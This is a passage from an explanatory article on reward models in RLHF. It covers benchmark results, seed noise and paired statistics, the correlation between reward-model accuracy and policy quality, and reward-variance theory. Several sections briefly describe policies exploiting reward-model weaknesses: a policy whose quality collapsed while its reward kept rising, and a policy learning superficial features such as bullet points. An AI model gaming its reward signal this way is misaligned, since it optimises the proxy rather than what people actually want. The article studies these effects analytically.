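- EnGRICH uses human critiques to train a helper model that lists the points a good critique should cover, and rewards the reward model for covering them correctly.

They then froze the four reward models and used each to train a policy from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO. Every run lasted 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step from the HelpSteer3 training set and eight answers per prompt, so each policy generated about 51,000 answers. All runs also used the same learning rate, sampling temperature and limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

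Because these reward models only compare pairs, Li and colleagues ran a double-elimination tournament among the eight answers to each prompt. The reward model judged each match, and an answer left the tournament after two losses. An answer's reward was

1 − (rank − 1) / 7,

so the winner got 1, the runner-up about 0.86 and the last answer 0. GRPO then standardised these rewards within the group. With no tied ranks, the eight advantages are always about ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. All four reward models therefore pushed on the policy with equal force, and the runs differed only in which answers got which advantage. The cost is that eight nearly identical answers produced as strong an update as eight very different ones.

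| Benchmark | Before training | After training with Outcome-GRPO | With RC-GRPO | With RM-NLHF | With EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

The EnGRICH policy scored highest on all three benchmarks. The other three policies improved on the two benchmarks that use a language-model judge but fell below the initial policy on IFEval, which uses a program to check responses. On the judged benchmarks alone, all four policies would have appeared to be successes.

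The IFEval differences are small in absolute terms. The benchmark has 541 prompts, so each of the three declines is four to seven prompts, which could easily be chance. EnGRICH's lead over Outcome-GRPO is 18 prompts, or 3.3 points. If the two policies' results were independent, the 95% interval around that lead would be about 4 points either way. Comparing the policies prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval. Li and colleagues report neither intervals nor repeated seeds for the policy runs. EnGRICH's consistent lead across three benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap.

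The experiment is a fairer comparison of the four finished reward models than of the methods used to train them. RC-GRPO needs human critiques, so it learned from 12,000 preference pairs, while the other methods used about 60,000. The smaller dataset may explain why its policy was weaker. All four reward models also trained on data from HelpSteer3, the source of the policy's prompts, so the results may not hold for prompts unlike those in HelpSteer3.

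### *Rubrics on Trial*: five rewards and three policies

Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison on three initial policies. Their rewards come from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular query should meet. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score is the share it meets, so every rubric's scores automatically fall between 0 and 1.

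The comparison covered five ways of writing rubrics. Direct, TICK and RocketEval prompt a language model to write the rubric in a single pass. ChaseTail refines rubrics by looking for differences between high-quality answers. *Rubrics on Trial* adds one criterion at a time, testing each on pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they meet it. A criterion is kept only if a judge prefers the answers that meet it.

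Yang and colleagues trained three policies, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for three epochs. They used about 2,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with eight answers per query. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria in every run. GPT-4.1 then judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and BiGGen-Bench, which has 765 tasks, each with its own scoring guide. The AlpacaEval results were as follows.

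| Rubric method | Qwen2.5-3B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled | Qwen3-4B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5-7B, raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 16.71 | 29.08 | 40.18 | 27.79 |
| Direct | 18.77 | 31.86 | 42.16 | 35.53 |
| TICK | 18.12 | 29.63 | 42.84 | 33.84 |
| RocketEval | 18.41 | 31.89 | 43.86 | 42.14 |
| ChaseTail | 19.43 | 35.73 | 43.71 | 46.39 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 20.56 | 38.54 | 43.95 | 47.07 |

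*Rubrics on Trial* came first in eight of the nine combinations of policy and benchmark when AlpacaEval was scored with length control and Arena-Hard with style control. The exception was BiGGen-Bench with the 7-billion-parameter policy, where ChaseTail scored 71.70 and *Rubrics on Trial* 71.61.

A judge's preferences can change the result of a comparison. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, RocketEval raised the raw win rate by 14.4 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.8. A developer who looked only at raw win rates would have seen RocketEval beat Direct by 6.6 points, but the two were level after the correction for length. Some of the extra length may still have been useful to readers.

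The other weakness of this evaluation, which length correction doesn't address, is that GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training signal and GPT-4.1, from the same family, judged the results. Any preferences the two models share would inflate the gains over the initial policy. They should distort the ranking of the five rubric methods less, because all five used the same checker, but the checker's own preferences can affect its scores more when a rubric is vague than when it is precise.

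Yang and colleagues also tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 healthcare conversations. GPT-4.1 was again the judge, but it had much less freedom to decide what mattered because physicians had written the criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* had the highest average for all three policies, by margins of 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, it raised the completeness score from 13.9 to 19.3 but the accuracy score only from 22.4 to 22.9, while RocketEval reached 24.6 on accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about correct medical information would therefore prefer RocketEval to *Rubrics on Trial*, despite its lower average.

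### Seed noise and paired runs

Neither of these experiments reports repeated runs, so it is hard to know which gaps would survive a repetition. Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores because the random seed, a number that controls the random choices in a run, affects the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers. Suppose a developer trains three policies with each of two reward models and gets these invented scores:

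| Seed | Reward model A | Reward model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 60.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 60.8 | 0.8 |

If the six runs are independent, the uncertainty in the difference comes from the spread within each column. The variances are 0.43 and 0.31, so the standard error is √(0.43/3 + 0.31/3), or about 0.50. Because there are so few runs, the 95% interval uses Student's t-distribution. For four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, which gives an interval of 0.8 ± 1.4, or about −0.6 to 2.2, so B might be no better than A. If the spread stayed the same, the developer would need about six seeds per reward model to bring the margin of error just below 0.8.

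A paired analysis instead uses the differences in the last column, which have a standard deviation of only 0.1 and therefore a standard error of 0.1/√3, or 0.058. The multiplier is larger, 4.30, because three differences leave two degrees of freedom. The interval is still much narrower, at 0.8 ± 0.25, because subtracting within each seed removes the variation shared by both reward models, which did badly on seed 2 and well on seed 3.

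Pairing is justified when the two runs in a pair share a source of variation and the developer decided to pair them before seeing the scores. For example, the two runs might use the same prompt order, or they might start from the same SFT checkpoint, with a different checkpoint for each pair. Using the same seed number in both runs may achieve little, because the policies diverge after the first few updates and the same random numbers then produce different answers. If the runs share nothing, pairing them wastes degrees of freedom. Matching A's seeds 1, 2 and 3 with B's seeds 3, 1 and 2 gives differences of 1.2, 1.6 and −0.4, and the interval widens to 0.8 ± 2.6. Trying several pairings and reporting the narrowest interval would be another form of searching for a good result.

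Repeating the policy runs accounts only for randomness in policy training, which is enough for choosing between two released reward models. Showing that one method of training reward models is better than another also requires training several reward models with each method, because retraining with a new seed produces a somewhat different reward model.

More seeds also can't show whether a result holds for other initial policies, because they only make the measurement more precise for the policy they start from. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Direct beat TICK on two of the three policies by length-controlled win rate and lost on the third. *Rubrics on Trial* led ChaseTail by 1.1, 2.8 and 0.2 points. If we treat the three policies as a sample of those a developer might train, the average lead is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.8 to 4.6. *Rubrics on Trial* led on all three,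 which is encouraging, but three policies from one model family are too few to say how large its lead would be on a fourth.

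## Does accuracy on preference benchmarks predict policy improvement?

More seeds and more initial policies make a comparison of reward models more reliable but multiply the compute it requires. Measuring preference accuracy instead would save most of that compute if accuracy ranked reward models in the same order as policy quality. To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of each reward model in a set, train a policy with each, and calculate the correlation between accuracy and policy quality. A correlation of 1 means that the plotted points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a falling straight line.

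Published correlations between benchmark accuracy and policy improvement range from below 0 to about 0.8. Most studies cover fewer than ten reward models, so some of that variation is due to chance. The correlation also depends on the training method and on how closely the benchmark resembles the final test of the policy.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues ran this test with people as judges. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors on pairs of answers from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and 32 answers to each prompt, all from the same language model, so a reward model has to separate right answers from wrong ones that may look very similar. The researchers measured nine popular reward models on both parts and used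 each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They didn't use PPO. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a cheaper method that trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β·log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β·log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss from reward model training, with β times the log-ratio of probabilities in place of each answer's score. At the start, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. The difference inside σ is now 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The policy has learned from the pair without generating anything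 new and without a score from a reward model.

Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models only to choose the preference pairs for training a policy. They sampled 16 answers from the initial policy for each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. Chatbot Arena visitors then compared the trained policies, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

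| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes (%) | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
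| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| None (initial policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

Whether this training helped depended on the reward model. Five of the nine policies scored above the initial policy's 1178, although the interval for one of them, trained with ArmoRM, overlaps the initial policy's. The other four scored slightly below the initial policy, within the margin of error. The best policy scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the initial policy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times as large, scored 1228.

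Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable prompts was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most predictive single subject. Among these nine reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tended to train worse policies.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's overall ranking of the 20 language models matched the human ranking. How closely the rankings matched had almost no relationship with the final Arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with people on only 56.6% of individual pairs, less than the 59.8% for a baseline that favours longer answers. Averaging over thousands of answers can hide many wrong choices on single prompts, which DPO learns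 from.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted policy improvement slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues standardised accuracy within six categories, such as coding and hard prompts. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they gave each reward model a score close to that of its lowest category. They suggest that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That is plausible, but a rise of 0.03 across nine reward models is weak evidence for it.

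DPO is an easier test of accuracy as a predictor than PPO would be, because the choice of DPO pairs, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. All the answers also came from the initial policy, so the reward models did not have to score the unfamiliar answers that a policy starts to write during PPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may carry more risk of overoptimisation and may require different qualities in a reward model.

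### How much can nine reward models show?

A correlation from nine reward models is imprecise. The usual way to calculate an interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r into

z = ½ · log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ).

With nine reward models, a correlation of r = 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy could be a weak predictor of DPO results or a nearly perfect one. The interval is calculated with the Fisher transformation, z = arctanh(r), which is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. Here z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41, which gives an interval for z of 0.22 to 1.82 before converting back to correlations. Thirty reward models with the same correlation would narrow the interval for r to about 0.57 to 0.88.

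Even this is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a random sample, and Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Collecting more votes wouldn't help much, because the margin of error on each Arena score is only about 10 points, while the nine scores span 44 points. The main limitation is that the sample has only nine reward models.

With so few reward models, one or two can also determine the result. The accuracies in the table above have a correlation of about 0.71 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models. Frick and three PPE coauthors were on the team that made Athene, but the voting was anonymous, so this is no reason to distrust the votes.

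Two other features of the experiment tend to raise the reported correlation. Chatbot Arena visitors both cast the benchmark's votes and judged the final policies, so the benchmark closely matched the test. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category on the same nine policies, and the highest of many noisy correlations usually overstates the true one.

### Why PPO is harder to predict than best-of-N

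Also in 2024, Wen and colleagues tested both best-of-N and PPO with their ten flipped-label reward models, using each in turn as the gold model. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench answer pairs that a reward model orders the same way as the gold model, and the outcome as the share of the available gain that the policy achieves.

| Relationship between accuracy and the share of the gain achieved | Best-of-N | PPO |
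|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row measures how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that choice gives the best policy, ½ if it gives the second best, and so on. Choosing at random among nine reward models would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is clearly better than that, but under PPO the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best policy. Reward models with similar accuracy also produced considerably different policies.

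PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers than best-of-N does. Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they built test sets from answers of different quality. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted results for best-of-N, while accuracy on pairs of excellent and middling answers best predicted results for PPO. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones therefore tests a skill that matters less as a PPO policy improves.

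How well accuracy predicts policy improvement also depends on the prompts. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories reached at most 0.34, so a developer who cares about mathematics should look at accuracy on mathematics. Under PPO, however, that correlation was only 0.15, lower than for accuracy on any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers other kinds. Rewording the benchmark's prompts without changing their meaning steadily weakened the rank correlation for PPO but had less effect for best-of-N.

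It is unclear whether a benchmark should use answers from the policy itself. For PPO, accuracy on the initial policy's own answers had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture and 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other language models. For best-of-N, the policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation, 0.64. Wen and colleagues conclude that answers from the policy being trained may not be necessary. The PPO figures favor using them, but the lead of 0.04 over the original mixture is smaller than the variation between test sets.

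Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. But when Wen and colleagues held the number of simulated human comparisons constant, the extra answers brought no significant advantage for PPO.

They also worked out what accuracy would reveal if a reward model's mistakes were purely random. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_r and σ. An answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is then better by an average of

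d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

points on the gold reward. Wen and colleagues solved for the relationship with accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it directly:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π.

| Accuracy | Gold reward gained per point of proxy reward |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

If this explanation were complete, accuracy would fully determine d, and selecting for higher proxy reward would always raise gold reward, if only slightly. Some pairs of proxy and gold models behaved this way under best-of-N. With another gold model, however, gold reward eventually fell as N grew for almost every proxy, even at similar levels of accuracy. Those proxies must have made systematic mistakes that selection could exploit, which accuracy doesn't distinguish from random ones.

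### Better reward models, similar policies

Flipping labels produces artificial differences between reward models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues instead improved their reward models as a developer normally would, by making them larger and giving them more data. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs labelled by a language model, or a larger mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the comparison is still unusually clear.

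| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain with best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average of 11 benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The policy trained with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench had the lowest average score. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more data raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy's average fell by 0.6. Best-of-16 correctly identified the most successful reward model, but greatly overstated its advantage over the smaller one trained on the same data.

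PPO improved all four policies, from an initial average of 56.8 to between 61.6 and 62.8. Even the smallest gain was four times the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst policies, and that gap could be partly noise from the training runs. It seems more likely that all four reward models were good enough and RewardBench scores didn't show which was slightly better than that accurate reward models did harm.

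The reward models differed more on individual tasks than in the overall average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the initial policy scored 46. Among the reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the larger one raised this to 58 and the smaller one to 53, which accounted for most of the larger one's advantage in the overall average. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture was 6.5 points worse on GSM8K but about five points better on AlpacaEval 2, so no single accuracy figure could have predicted both results.

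A larger reward model was more useful when the training prompts were relevant to the task. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on mathematics prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts. But when Ivison and colleagues mixed mathematics and coding prompts into the general set, the overall average fell slightly for all four reward models.

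*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The study used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. The reward models were checkpoints from the training of Longformer, a text model for long inputs. Later checkpoints were generally more accurate, and accuracy across checkpoints ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. A reward model of intermediate accuracy produced the best policy on all three tasks and for all three policy sizes.

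This is weak evidence for a general rule. The judges were three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely better than the best reward models being tested. A judge's random mistakes average out over hundreds of questions, but its systematic mistakes don't, and it may wrongly penalise a policy that avoids them. Chen and colleagues show the results only as plots and list a single random seed. Their focus on the best policy also makes a paradox easy to find, because if ten reward models were equally good, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten.

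### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments with newer models also find that general benchmarks predict policy improvement poorly, but some find that benchmarks matching the training goal predict it much better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has the largest sample, 17 reward models. The researchers used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, with GRPO, then tested the resulting policies on cultural knowledge and on answers to questions from different cultures.

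One study compared how well accuracy on two benchmarks predicts policy quality. M-RewardBench is a general multilingual benchmark. CARB, which the study introduced, covers ten languages and tests whether a reward model picks the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality (a correlation of at most about 0.32 in either direction), while CARB accuracy explained more than 60% (a correlation of at least 0.77). All the policies came from the same initial checkpoint and training method, so the contrast comes from the benchmarks.

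*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge whether an answer satisfies an individual user. The two answers in each of its 2,830 pairs are deliberately close in general quality but differ in whether they cover what that user wanted. The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO, and a larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's criteria. The benchmark's ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies trained with them, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.

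The comparison probably covered only six reward models, because these figures are all multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations are when six items are ranked without ties. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.9. The new benchmark may be better than the older ones, but this experiment can't show that it is.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the most worrying example. They used generative reward models to train Qwen3-8B on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two of these reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

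| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The reward rose steadily during training with both reward models. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues then used Gemini-3-Pro to compare the reward models' critiques with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference explanations, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a reward model might prefer the better answer because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points.

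Across all their reward models, apparently seven, Lai and colleagues report correlations between accuracy and final policy quality of 0.37 for HelpSteer3, 0.38 for RewardBench 2 and 0.22 for PPE. Without RRM-32B, their published scores give correlations of about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. The other six all share the policy's Qwen3 lineage, so RRM-32B may differ from them in more than reasoning quality.

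The table compares these results with Frick and colleagues' result. The intervals use Fisher's formula, which is only approximate for such small samples and for rank correlations.

| Study | Benchmark | Reward models | Correlation with policy quality | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues (DPO) | PPE, human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | CARB | 17 | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91, at 0.77 |
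| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | M-RewardBench | 17 | at most 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69, at 0.32 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own | probably 6 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| Lai and colleagues | HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Lai and colleagues, without RRM-32B | HelpSteer3 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.0 to 0.98 |

Even the low correlations are mostly compatible with a fairly strong relationship, and the high ones with a weak relationship. Frick and colleagues and the two studies of cultural and personal preferences each found that their new benchmark predicted better than existing ones. A good benchmark designer would aim for that result, but someone who didn't build the benchmark needs to confirm it.

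### Filtering out weak reward models and choosing among good ones

The evidence that accuracy predicts policy improvement is strongest when the reward models differ widely. Wen and colleagues found a positive relationship between the two across reward models with very different amounts of label noise. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, RewardBench 2 scores roughly tracked policy performance among low-scoring reward models, but the decent and good ones mostly produced similar policies. One of their reward models had reversed preferences, which any reasonable accuracy test would also have detected.

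Most of the evidence against accuracy as a predictor of policy improvement comes from reward models that had already passed an accuracy test. Suppose a developer in 2024 wanted to use DPO but couldn't use the two Athene reward models. The most accurate of the remaining seven, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, trained a policy that scored 1176, no better than the initial policy. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was about three percentage points less accurate, but its policy scored 1200.

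These two sets of findings don't contradict each other. A correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ as well as on how closely policy quality follows accuracy. Suppose that accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of r across all reward models, and a developer considers only a subset whose accuracies have u times the original spread. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation within the subset is

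r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of r = 0.8, halving the spread in accuracy lowers the correlation to 0.55, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.32. A given difference in accuracy would still predict the same difference in policy quality, but the remaining differences in accuracy would be small compared with everything else that affects the policy. We should therefore expect a low correlation among leading reward models even if accuracy is a good measure overall.

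A narrow range can't explain every failure, though, because it weakens a correlation without making it negative, and Frick and colleagues found a negative one for RewardBench. With nine reward models that could be chance, or RewardBench scores may have been higher for something that Chatbot Arena voters disliked. The collapse with RRM-32B is also much larger than ordinary scatter would suggest. As Razin and colleagues argue, the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers also matters.

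How much a developer loses by relying on accuracy depends on the kind of failure. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have given average quality 1.2 points below the best choice, but the policy would still have improved by 4.8 points. A developer who picked RRM-32B for its slightly higher accuracy on two of three benchmarks would have had a failed run. Accuracy is therefore useful for cutting a long list of reward models to a few, preferably when measured on prompts and preferences like those the policy will face. Among those few, a lead of one or two points in accuracy is a poor reason to skip a trial run.

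## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy partly because accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues developed a theory of how those gaps affect training speed and tested it on small language models.

### Reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's answers to one prompt:

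Var(r) = E[ (r(y) − m)² ],

where y is an answer sampled from the policy and m is the average score of such answers. It is also half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers, y and y′. To see this, write the gap as (r(y) − m) − (r(y′) − m) and square it. Each squared deviation averages to the variance, and the cross term averages to zero because the two answers are independent. The average squared gap is therefore 2·Var(r).

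Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.70 and the variance is 0.61. Two sampled answers differ by one point 42% of the time and by two points 20% of the time, so the average squared gap is 0.42 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.22, which is twice the variance.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. The score of an answer that the policy almost never generates barely affects the variance.

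### Why a small spread means a small gradient

The gradient of the expected score, which tells the optimiser how to change the policy's weights, is

∇E[r(y)] = E[ (r(y) − m) · ∇ log π(y) ].

Each answer's term in the policy gradient raises or lowers that answer's probability in proportion to the distance between its score and the average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, each term has only a weak effect. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y).

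In the three-answer example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer. The gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. With the true rewards, the three gradients are −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. A reward model that ranks the answers the same way but has a tenth of the spread between scores gives −0.035, 0.009 and 0.026.

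If training includes a KL penalty, weaker scores also change the final policy less. The table shows the policy that maximises the penalised objective at β = 1 for four reward models.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Final probabilities | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | – | – | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Equal to the truth | 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.61 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 |
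| A tenth of the spread | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0.006 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.76 |
| One pair wrong | 0.1, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.24, 0.13, 0.63 | 1.40 |
| Reversed | 2, 1, 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.61 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 | 0.26 |

The compressed reward model is perfectly accurate but achieves less than a tenth of the gain from the true rewards. The reward model with one pair wrong does slightly better than the true rewards because it separates the best answer more sharply from the other two. It also moves the policy further, to a KL divergence of 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the true rewards. If β were 0.83, the true rewards would move the policy equally far and reach 1.46. No reward model can beat the true rewards at the same KL divergence, but when β is fixed, the divergence can differ between reward models.

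The reversed reward model has the same variance as the truth and makes the policy much worse. When β is large, the gain in true reward is approximately

Cov(score, true reward) / β,

where the covariance is over the initial policy's answers. The covariance is the standard deviation of the scores, times the standard deviation of the true rewards, times the correlation between the two. A wide spread therefore magnifies the effect of the scores whether they point in the right direction or the wrong one. For the compressed reward model, the formula predicts a gain of 0.061, and the exact figure is 0.062.

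### Three theorems and their assumptions

Razin and colleagues prove three results about how long training takes. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from sampled answers.

The most general result applies to any language model that produces its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which is the usual design. The time t needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a chosen amount satisfies

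t ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen gain, β, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides V by 100, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 4.6.

The power of one third comes from how the proof bounds the gradient. It splits the answers into those that score within c of the average and those that score further away. The nearby answers contribute at most an amount proportional to c. The distant ones have a total probability of at most V/c² and contribute at most an amount proportional to that. Choosing c proportional to V^(1/3) balances the two bounds. A small initial gradient could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that a low reward variance can rise only slowly.

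The theorem gives a minimum training time, so high variance allows fast training but doesn't guarantee it. The bound is also too loose to predict real training times, because C shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length.

The other two results also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every possible answer to every prompt, so what it learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. For any initial tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes a given gain in true reward take arbitrarily long. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one that produces the same gain in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of one particular good answer. The accurate reward model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them scores that are very close together. The inaccurate one scores that good answer far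 above the rest, which it can rank in the wrong order. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed of training, but it doesn't show that accuracy does harm.

The last theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose reward model A gives a high score only to one good answer, and reward model B only to another. A policy that often writes the answer A scores highly learns quickly from A and arbitrarily slowly from B. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the answer B scores highly. The proof gives both policies the same initial true reward, so the difference doesn't come from one policy being better.

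These theorems concern extreme reward models constructed for the proofs, and they apply only to gradient-based training. For best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Six reward models and a Pythia policy

To test whether the effect appears in practice, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model from 2023, with RLOO. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs, some written by the initial policy and some from the original dataset, all labelled by ArmoRM.

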